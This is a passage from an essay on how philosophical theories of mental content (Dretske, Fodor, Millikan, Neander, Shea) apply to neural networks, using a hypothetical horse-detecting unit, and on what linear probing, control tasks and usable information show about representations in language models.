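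Resemblance can still be a source of content in systems that exploit it. Shea also describes a case where a real resemblance is not the source of content. If someone prints a list of names and announces that larger type means a taller person, the sizes of the type correspond to the heights of the people, but they represent heights because of the announcement. A row of activation patterns that matches a row of towns could be like the type on that list, getting its content from something other than the match, or it could be like the rat's place cells. Which it is depends on how the later layers use the row.

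## Cause, function and use as conditions on content

A structure inside a network contributes to content only if the network uses it. The horse unit has no such structure. It either fires or doesn't, so its content has to come from what makes it fire, what its firing does, or how it arose. Philosophers have built theories on each of these.

### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from a strict idea of what it is for one event to carry information about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the version that bears on content. An event of type R indicates a state of affairs of type C if and only if

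P(C | R) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions, hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if nothing but visitors rings the doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels start to ring them too, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, even on the occasions when there is one.

Suppose the 1,000 photographs are typical of what the network sees. The unit fires 420 times, and 380 of those photographs show horses, so P(horse | fires) is 380/420, or about 0.90. By Dretske's definition, the firing indicates "horse or cow at dusk", because all 420 photographs fit that description. It also indicates "picture with that outline" and "animal", but it does not indicate "horse", because 40 of the photographs show no horse. The 20 horses that the unit misses make no difference, because the definition concerns only what is true when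 the unit fires. The theory therefore gives the unit several contents, and its firing cannot be wrong about any of them.

If daylight is a channel condition, only the daylight photographs count, and in those the unit fires only for horses. But we would presumably choose daylight because we already take the unit to be a horse detector. The Stanford Encyclopedia article warns that it may be hard to specify channel conditions without this kind of circularity.

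Dretske distinguished indicating from representing, because a state can represent something false but cannot indicate it. From 1986 he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when selection or learning recruits it because of what it indicates. The unit's content would then depend on its training photographs. If they all showed animals by day, the unit indicated horses during training, and its later firing for cows at dusk is a mistake. If they included cows at dusk that made it fire, it never strictly indicated horses, so training could not have recruited it for doing so. Fodor doubted that real learners often meet this standard, because they would have to make no false identifications while learning.

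Dretske worried about a different problem, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but not if they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distal condition, here low oxygen, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of cues could be the content instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which fixes the list after all. The objection applies in much the same way to a network released with frozen weights, because its list of cues is fixed from the day of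 release.

### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he developed in the late 1980s, does not appeal to history. Let HORSE be the internal symbol that horses normally trigger. It means "horse" if horses cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, while horses would go on causing it even if the other things stopped. When a person mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow triggers HORSE because it looks like something that already does. If horses stopped triggering HORSE, cows would too. But if the person learned to look for horns, cows would stop triggering it while horses still did.

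Fodor's theory also covers cases without error. Hearing a friend talk about a childhood dog may make someone think of a childhood cat, which triggers CAT. If states represented whatever causes them, CAT would then mean "cat or talk of dogs". On Fodor's account it still means "cat", because talk of dogs would not trigger CAT without the link between CAT and cats.

To apply this to the horse unit, suppose it responds to horses' manes, coats and gaits as well as to their outline. Engineers could then retrain it to ignore cows at dusk while still firing for horses. If they instead removed its response to everything about horses, including the outline, cows at dusk would no longer trigger it, because they did so only through the outline. The unit's response to cows depends on its response to horses, but not the reverse, so by this test the unit means "horse".

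Suppose instead that the unit responds only to the outline. Then any change that stops it from firing for cows at dusk also stops it from firing for horses. Both links depend on the link from the outline to the unit. That link depends on neither of them, because a drawing with the same outline would also trigger the unit. The theory therefore seems to assign the unit the content "picture with that outline". Like Dretske's revised theory, it gives a state a distal content only if the distal thing can trigger that state in several ways.

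It is also unclear what counts as breaking a link. Many different changes to a network's weights would stop it from responding to horses, and they would affect its response to cows in different ways. Fodor's theory needs a reason to consider some of these changes and ignore the others. The theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this presumably means one whose systems are working properly. The theory would then need an account of what those systems are supposed to do.

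### Millikan on the consumer

Teleosemantics starts from that account. On the usual version, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Similarly, teleosemantics explains misrepresentation as the failure of a state, or of the system that produces it, to perform its function.

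In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, a state's content depends on its consumer, meaning whatever uses the state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. Inside a single animal, the consumer is a later system. The content is what had to be true for using the state to succeed on the past occasions when doing so helped the consumer do its job, and so helped such consumers spread. For example, a frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the state that triggers the tongue represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake.

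Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, states the idea as a formula. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its purpose is to bring about E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the horse unit, R is the firing, B is the label "horse", and E is a correct label. The label "horse" is correct if the photograph shows a horse, so the unit represents "horse", and all 40 firings for dusk cows are errors.

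This result does not depend on how often the unit is right. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle, and looking up needlessly does little harm compared with failing to look up when there is one. Similarly, the horse unit could fire for more cows than horses and still represent "horse", which Dretske's original definition rules out.

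One difficulty is that successful use depends on many conditions. Catching a fly helped an ancestral frog only if the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was nearby. Critics have argued that the frog's state must then represent "uninfected food with no crow around". A correct label likewise depended on the annotator recognising the horse in the photograph, but it would be odd to say that the unit represents "horse that an annotator would recognise".

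Papineau reduces the problem by distinguishing a part's specific function from its further effects. If oxygen fails to reach the muscles, the lungs may be at fault while the heart does its own job. The heart's specific function is therefore to pump, although pumping matters only because of its effects. Likewise, a state that helps a thirsty animal find water represents water, whether or not the animal's stomach can use it. This distinction deals with the case of the infected fly, at least if the frog has something like a desire for food rather than a general drive to survive. It also allows different parts of one visual system to represent different things. For example, an edge detector represents edges because the next stage processes its output in a way that suits edges.

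Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show that Millikan's theory can give the wrong content. A mutation makes a kimu's brain go into state B when it sees red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this and climb a hill each morning to look at red things. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbing kimu survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because climbing helped the kimu survive by taking them away from snorf. Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red, since the kimu would run to join the snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

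Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. An animal can surely represent something as food, even though nutrition is invisible. Both sides have a point, since they want content to explain different things. To predict what the kimu will do next, we need to know that B responds to red, but to explain why kimu have the state at all, we need to know about the snorf.

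### Neander on the producer

On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to, so the kimu's state represents red. Selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has. The frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. It responded to something small, dark and moving, so that is what the frog's state represents. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore represents it correctly. A frog with damage to its thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own leg, and it then misrepresents what it sees. Neander argues that attributing this content fits the science of vision, which explains how animals first detect visible features and later work out invisible properties.

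She adds a condition about means and ends to avoid proximal content. The frog's visual system responds to the prey by responding to light from the prey, so selection favoured both responses. But it favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the prey, not the other way round. The content is therefore the prey's visible features rather than the pattern of light.

Neander offered the theory for the perceptual states of animals, but it extends naturally to the horse unit if training counts as a kind of selection. The unit can detect an animal's shape, but not whether something with that shape really is a horse. It responds to the shape in front of the camera by responding to an outline in the picture. So the content should be something like "horse-shaped thing". A cow at dusk is not horse-shaped, even if poor light gives its picture the same outline as a horse's, so the 40 firings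 are still errors.

If a unit fires in response to a photograph of a life-size statue of a horse, and the correct label for the photograph is "no horse", the firing is an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

### Shea's task functions

Shea's version of teleosemantics rests on a system's task functions. A task function is the production of a robust and stabilised outcome, the kind that made the rat's place cells count as a map. A designer's purpose can also give a system a task function, but for networks the most relevant source is learning with feedback. A rat that has learned which lever delivers food presses that lever now because earlier presses brought food. Getting food from the lever is then one of its task functions, even if no ancestor of the rat ever saw a lever.

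A state's content comes from the correlation, or the exploited structural correspondence, that most directly explains how the system carries out its task. The horse network labels 940 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. It would label all 1,000 correctly if the unit matched "horse" perfectly, but only 950 if the unit matched "horse or cow at dusk" perfectly. The unit already matches the outline perfectly, and the total is still 940. The correlation with horses therefore explains the network's success, and the other two help only to the extent that they coincide with it.

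Harding's test favoured "horse" for a similar reason, but it used a stipulated task, whereas Shea identifies the task from the system's history or design. For a network, that history is mostly its training.

### What gradient descent selects for

Engineers train most networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and then repeatedly adjust every weight in the direction that lowers it:

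new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight),

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A common loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30.

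A simple case shows what this does to the horse unit. Suppose the final layer multiplies the unit's activation by 3, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability p that the photograph shows a horse, using the standard S-shaped logistic function. Let y be 1 if the correct label is "horse" and 0 if it is "no horse". The slope of the loss with respect to the unit's activation is then

3 × (p − y).

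If p is 0.9 whenever the unit fires, the slope for a horse is 3 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.3, so training nudges the activation up. For a dusk cow, the slope is 3 × (0.9 − 0) = 2.7, so training pushes the activation down nine times as hard.

This helps with a doubt that a reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised about brains. If none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against mistaking one for a horse, so it is unclear why the mistake should count as a malfunction. With a network, we can check whether the training set contained correctly labeled images of cows at dusk. If it did, training did act to reduce the unit's response to them.

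The errors can still persist, because the same weights may make the unit respond to both dusk cows and horses. If so, the 380 upward nudges of 0.3 total 114 and the 40 downward pushes of 2.7 total 108, so they nearly cancel and the unit goes on firing for both. Like the vervets' false alarms, the firings for dusk cows are then a harmful side effect of a useful response.

Philosophers disagree about whether a process like gradient descent can create functions. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce. Justin Garson has proposed that it is enough for some items to last longer than others, so the strengthening and weakening of connections in a brain would count as selection. Gradient descent resembles natural selection even less, because it adjusts a single network and calculates the direction of each change before making it.

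Training fits an older definition of function by Larry Wright, on which Z is the function of X if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. A trained weight has its value because values like that lowered the loss. But Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole, the current passing through him keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity through him, so by this definition conducting electricity is the function of his grip. Shea's appeal to feedback gives a better reason to think that training creates functions, since the loss is feedback on how well the network did.

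If training does create functions, the standard it sets applies directly only to outputs. It applies to an inner state only through that state's effect on outputs, so the state's content depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a second unit fires only for cows at dusk and cancels the effect of the horse unit on those photographs, so that p falls to 0.01. The slope for a dusk cow is then 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, and training barely reduces the horse unit's response to it. That response no longer leads to wrong labels, and "horse or cow at dusk" describes what the unit contributes at least as well as "horse" does. So two units that fire for the same photographs can differ in content because of how the rest of the network processes their outputs.

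The standard also depends on the labels. If annotators had mislabeled the 40 dusk cows as horses, gradient descent would have reinforced the unit's firing at them. Those firings would be correct by the standard of the feedback but wrong by the standard of the engineers, who wanted a network that finds horses. Shea's theory allows both learning and design to supply task functions, so it appears to count the same firings as both correct and incorrect.

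Language models raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Initial training typically scores a model on how well it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Petersen points out that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be doing well by that standard, since people write such sentences. The loss gives a clear sense in which a prediction of text can be wrong, but it does not by itself establish whether the model's inner states are also about the world that the text describes.

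### Functions that do not settle the content

Fodor objected that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. If all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally good for the frog, so natural selection cannot favor one over the other. The usual reply is that a trait is selected *for* a property only if that property caused the trait to spread, as pumping caused hearts to spread and thumping did not, even though the two always occur together.

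The reply works for side effects such as thumping, but less well for properties that are steps in one causal process. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope live higher up, where the grazing is better. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. It likewise favoured the frog's detector both for responding to small, dark, moving things and for getting the frog fed. Millikan and Neander pick different parts of the process, and the history of selection alone doesn't determine which of them is right.

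Training data can have the same effect. Suppose every training photograph of a horse carries the photographer's watermark, and a unit learns to fire for the watermark. The unit is sensitive only to the watermark, so Neander's theory should imply that it represents the watermark. Its firing led to correct labels because the photographs showed horses, so Millikan's theory should imply that it represents "horse". An engineer needs to know both what the unit responds to and why its firing led to correct labels, because the unit will fail on photographs of horses without the watermark.

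One response is to accept that some states have no single content. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a theory can describe a state correctly while assigning it several candidate contents. Vague words such as "tall" suggest that some indeterminacy of meaning is real. A theory can accept this indeterminacy and still rule out most contents for a given state.

For the original horse unit, the candidates might be "horse" and "horse-shaped thing". There would then be no definite answer to whether the unit is wrong about the statue. But firing for a cow at dusk is an error on both candidates, so we could say that the unit misrepresents cows at dusk without choosing between the candidates. That is often enough to explain a network's mistakes. It would not be enough for the watermark unit, because whether that unit is wrong about the photographs on which the network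 fails depends on which candidate we choose.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, two systems can be physically identical and differ in content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him, Swampman, who walks and talks as he does. But no part of Swampman is a product of selection or learning, so on a teleosemantic theory his brain states have no functions. It follows that he has no beliefs and that his perceptions represent nothing, which most people find hard to accept.

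The equivalent for networks is a set of random starting weights that happens to match those of the trained horse network. A copy of the trained network would be different, because its weights result from training. The randomly matched network would label every photograph as the trained one does, and its horse unit would get the same result as the trained unit on every test of information and use. Yet teleosemantics implies that the trained unit represents horses and the matching unit represents nothing. No one will ever come across such a network, but if teleosemantics is right, no study of any network's weights and activations could establish what it represents without some evidence about how it came to have them.

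One of the two main replies from defenders of teleosemantics draws on an example from Dretske. He imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles a perfect replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge does not move. We might want to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody made it to measure anything, so it is not failing to do its job. We may be wrong to think that Swampman has thoughts for the same reason, since nothing gave his internal states a function.

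The other reply, from Millikan and Neander, is that intuitions about Swampman don't count as evidence. Before anyone knew chemistry, people would have called any clear, drinkable liquid "water", and they would have been wrong about a liquid that wasn't H₂O. Similarly, representation may depend on history even if our everyday idea of it doesn't include history. Biologists do classify things by history. A kidney that no longer filters blood is still a kidney, and a classification based only on what things can do now would exclude it.

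These replies show that the verdict on Swampman is not absurd, but they don't show that it is true. The comparison with water assumes that the best theory of representation will turn out to be historical. Landau and Keren describe a more moderate answer from Shea, in which Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears but acquires them as he deals with his surroundings, gets feedback, and settles into patterns of success and failure. The lucky network could likewise acquire contents if engineers trained it further, even if the training changed its weights very little. Content would still require some history under Shea's answer, but a shorter one.

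### Whether function presupposes representation

Even if function explains why a state means one thing rather than another, it may not explain how a system that represents nothing could come to represent something. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and four other traditions all fail to explain this transition. Natural selection does not depend on representation, but Wu objects that teleosemantics applies only to states that later processes already use to guide behaviour. A system with such states, Wu says, is already organised to represent, so teleosemantics assumes the organisation whose origin it needed to explain. Explaining that organisation by an earlier one of the same kind raises the same question again.

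In a network, at least, we can describe how the use originates without mentioning representation. Before training, the horse unit's response to photographs is random, and the later layers multiply its activation by random weights, so nothing uses the unit to find horses. If the unit's activation happens to correlate slightly with horses, gradient descent adjusts the later layers to rely on it, and their reliance leads gradient descent to make the unit respond to horses more accurately. The producer (the unit) and the consumer (the later layers) develop together, and neither has to represent anything first.

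Wu anticipates this kind of answer and objects that a physical description specifies which states exist and what they cause, but does not explain why any of them counts as a representation. A defender of teleosemantics will say that being a representation just is having such a history and use, much as being water just is being H₂O, so nothing further needs explaining. The two sides then disagree about how much representation requires. Wu requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, and its failures to count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only for an outside observer. Training a classifier doesn't obviously produce either of these. But most versions of teleosemantics were never meant to provide the second, so Wu's objection is strongest against someone who already thinks that a system must be able to register its own mistakes.

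### Error as failed prediction

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object to basing a state's content on its evolutionary history, because that history lies outside the system and so cannot affect what the system does. On their account, a state represents snakes if the system that has it could discover that it was wrong. For example, someone who takes a rope for a snake expects it to move and perhaps to bite, and realises their mistake when it does neither.

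The account treats a concept as a set of patterns that should each be either wholly present or wholly absent. For salt, one pattern joins tasting with a salty taste, and another joins looking with seeing white. If someone tastes white grains and they are not salty, the first pattern is only half present, which is evidence that the grains are not salt. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small neural circuit that distinguishes salt from sugar in this way, using separate kinds of error unit for things that are missing and things that should not be present. The simulation shows that the idea can work, but not that brains or existing networks do anything similar.

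An ordinary image classifier, in which signals run straight from input to output, has no such expectations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya consider a network that judges age from wrinkles and is shown a young face with painted wrinkles. They say the network makes no mistake from its own point of view, because the wrinkles it detects are in the picture. By the same reasoning, the horse unit correctly detects an outline. The network generates no expectation of a plain brown flank when the light improves, so it has no way to detect its mistake about a cow seen at dusk.

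Requiring that a system be able to detect its own mistakes seems too strong as a condition on all representation. A frog that fills its stomach with pellets has made a mistake that matters to the frog, whether or not anything in its brain registers it. The objection about history also confuses how a unit responds to a photograph with why the network contains a unit that responds that way. The response depends only on the unit's present state. The reason the network contains such a unit depends on its training, and teleosemantics needs history only to explain this.

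A failed prediction does not always mean that the system misidentified the object. If someone paints stripes on a horse, a system that recognised the horse may wrongly predict a plain coat. To say that the system was wrong only about the coat, we need a way to tell which of its states was at fault. The salt circuit also depends on units for "salty" and "white", whose contents the account takes for granted.

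Prediction-based and function-based accounts agree more closely when the training task is itself prediction. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the next frame of a video. A cow stands in a dark field, the horse unit fires, and the network predicts that the beam of a torch will show a brown flank. The next frame shows black and white patches instead, and during training this error increases the loss. Millikan's theory, Shea's theory and the prediction-based account all give grounds for calling the firing a mistake, as long as it caused the network to predict a brown flank. A researcher could test that by silencing the unit and checking whether the prediction changes.

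## What probing shows

Researchers need a candidate for the state that represents horses before they can silence it. They usually look for one by probing, which requires only recorded activations and labels marking which inputs have the property. Probing bears most directly on Harding's information criterion, and it does not change the network's processing.

### Training and testing a linear probe

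A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. For a quantity such as a town's position, the prediction is

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations for one input, w is a list of weights with one per unit, and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that make the squared errors on a set of labelled examples as small as possible, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights. The network's own weights stay fixed. For categories such as "noun" and "verb", the probe computes one score per category and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax(Ah + b), where A contains a row of weights for each category.

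In the four-town example, each pattern had a score of 0, 1, 3 or 6 along a known direction, so a weight of 10 and a constant of 0 give the positions exactly. In practice, the direction has to be found by training the probe. A probe on a layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 weights, so with only four towns, training would almost always find weights that fit, even if the positions had been assigned at random. Researchers therefore test the probe on inputs that were not used to train it.

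The usual score for quantities is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

Suppose a probe trained on other towns places Ashby, Barton, Corley and Denham at 5, 10, 25 and 60 km. The squared errors add up to 50, and the squared distances of the true positions from their mean add up to 2,100. R² is therefore about 0.98, compared with 0 for guessing the mean every time.

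A high score on new inputs shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a function of a known, simple form can predict the property from the activations. The probe also gives the researcher a direction, w, to investigate.

### Information that was already in the input

Once training is over, a layer's activations h depend only on the input x. If Z is some property of the world that the input carries news of, the data processing inequality says that

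I(h; Z) ≤ I(x; Z).

Processing can lose information about the world, but it cannot add any that the input lacked. If a person can tell from each of the 1,000 photographs whether it shows a horse, the pixels carry all 0.97 bits of information about that question. The horse unit keeps 0.65 bits, and no layer can have more than 0.97.

A layer can contain information about a feature without any training. Even with random weights, it keeps all the information in its input if it gives every input a different pattern of activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve their input. If only one town is called Ashby, the name already determines the town's position, and no later layer can carry more information about it. The network's weights may well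 reflect what it learned about geography, but the mutual information between activations and positions doesn't measure that.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the information criterion as enough mutual information for someone to train a successful probe. Mutual information and a trainable probe are separate requirements. An encrypted message may have high mutual information with its subject even though no probe that anyone could train would decode it.

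### Usable information and its direction

The encrypted message is the starting point of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to a set V of decoders that an observer is able to use. A decoder f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y of the property. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any decoder in V achieves,

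I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the decoder receives no input. Since −log f[x](y) measures how surprising the true value is to the decoder, usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces the best available decoder's average surprise. If the decoders are linear and predict with a bell curve of fixed width, I_V equals R² times the variance of Y. A study that reports R² for a linear probe is therefore already measuring usable information.

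Usable information can increase from layer to layer, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Suppose units A and B are each 1 or 0, independently and equally often, and the property is whether they differ. No linear probe on A and B can do better than a constant guess, so R² is 0. If a unit in the next layer computes |A − B|, a linear probe on that unit gets an R² of 1. The mutual information with the property is 1 bit in both layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A probe that fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 20 is evidence that the layers between them made the property easier to decode.

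Usable information can also be asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. For decoders limited to feasible computation, the primes therefore carry plenty of usable information about the product, while the product carries almost none about the primes. One form of the symmetry objection was that mutual information is symmetric, so this asymmetry might seem to answer it.

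For the four towns, however, the asymmetry comes only from the units. A linear decoder perfectly predicts positions from scores and scores from positions, so R² is 1 both ways. With perfect prediction, the usable information equals the variance of the predicted quantity, which is 525 for the positions in kilometres and 5.25 for the scores. If we measured the road in units of 10 km, the two figures would be equal.

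The asymmetry in usable information may give the wrong answer about which of two things represents the other. Xu and colleagues mention that several methods for discovering causes assume that effects are easier to predict from causes than causes from effects. If that is right, and the representation is whichever side makes the other easier to predict, then horses represent the horse unit, because a perceptual state is an effect of the thing it represents. The asymmetry also depends on the decoder. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as relative to an observer, and notes that it reduces to Shannon's symmetric measure when the observer can use every possible function.

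So the asymmetry reflects the decoder's limits, and it matters to representation only if the decoder does. It would matter more if V contained the functions that the network's own later layers can compute, rather than those a researcher finds convenient. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about the retina, which one could say represents the identity of objects for the person whose brain can decode it, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. With V chosen this way, the two sides differ because later layers take the patterns as input, while the towns take no input from the patterns. But that is Shea's answer to the symmetry objection, in which the direction of representation comes from the later layers' use of the patterns. Usable information measures how much those layers could extract.

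### Control tasks and selectivity

If a flexible probe can learn almost anything, some of its accuracy may come from its own learning and not from how the network arranges its activations. Hewitt and Liang tried to measure how much. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a list of activations depending on the sentence around it, for 45 parts of speech. They then invented a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might count as a preposition throughout. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined

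selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probes' accuracies for parts of speech are almost identical, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo organises words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden units to ten barely reduced accuracy and made it harder for the probe to memorise tags.

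Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, but probes on the second are much more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes rely more on recognising the word, which is often enough to guess its part of speech. In support of this, a linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, with a selectivity of only 20.6, on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. Without that baseline, a reader who saw 97.2 per cent would probably give the trained layers too much credit.

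*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being unlike language. The task gives a word such as "love" a single tag, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

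The paper responds by rightly questioning the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. Each control tag depends only on the word, so activations that preserve the word's identity contain all the information about its tag. The control task measures how easily a given probe can extract an arbitrary fact about a word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number increases with the probe's complexity, so memorising a long list of tags takes many bits.

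Researchers still use control tasks. High selectivity shows that the probe extracts a property more easily than it extracts arbitrary labels, but a close correlate of the property, such as a word's ending, could produce the same gap. Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions than Hewitt and Liang did. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property.

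A more careful approach is to design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe takes a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicts whether patching it (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. At the main layers, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position cannot explain those margins, but a shortcut the study didn't control for still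 could.

### Properties that the task does not need

These controls test whether a probe has found the property or something else, but a probe can also find a property that does nothing for the network. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model find the right answer. They trained other copies of the models on equally large samples of the ordinary data, then probed all the models for tense.

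Restricting the training sentences made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. In one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8 per cent after training on only past-tense sentences and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same network from random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But probes could still decode tense above chance in models that started from random vectors and were trained only on past-tense sentences.

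An artificial task showed the same thing more clearly. The models had to classify pairs of strings by whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings, after the first letter. A probe could detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information, presumably because they had less room for it.

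These models were small by later standards, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the design behind today's language models, to future work. The figures are therefore limited evidence of how often networks store useless information. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the inference from "a probe can decode this" to "the network relies on this".

The result matters for theories of content based on function. On Shea's theory or Millikan's, a network's states do not represent the presence of a *c* if training never rewarded the network for distinguishing strings with a *c*, however well a probe detects it. Tense is a less clear case in the models that started from pretrained word vectors, because the training that produced those vectors may have rewarded information about tense. Probing accuracy can't show whether it did. Harding's test for use could at least show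 that a model doesn't need the information, if performance doesn't drop. A drop would be harder to interpret.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known probes for facts about the world come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract a literal map from a language model. They collected six sets of names with known places or dates, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra", and ran each name through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They recorded the activations for the last token of the name at every layer, then trained linear probes on them, with the penalty described above, to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, were as follows.

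| Names | Number | R² | Group left out | Error, group included | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
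| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The R² figures come from a layer 60 per cent of the way through the model. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better. More flexible probes with 256 hidden units scored only slightly higher, which suggests that the information is encoded almost linearly. Prompting the model for the location hardly changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

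Gurnee and Tegmark raise a good objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and represents nothing else about location. To predict latitude, a probe could multiply the "in France" value by about 46 degrees north, the "in Japan" value by about 36, and so on, then add the products. It would place every town at the centre of its country and still score well on a world map. The probe would have learned the geography from its labels, while the model represented only which country each town is in.

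To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. If each country had its own independent direction, training without Japan would not give Japan's direction any particular weight, and the probe should not tend to place Japanese towns near Japan. The error for a place, shown in the table's error columns, is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, to 0.164, still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

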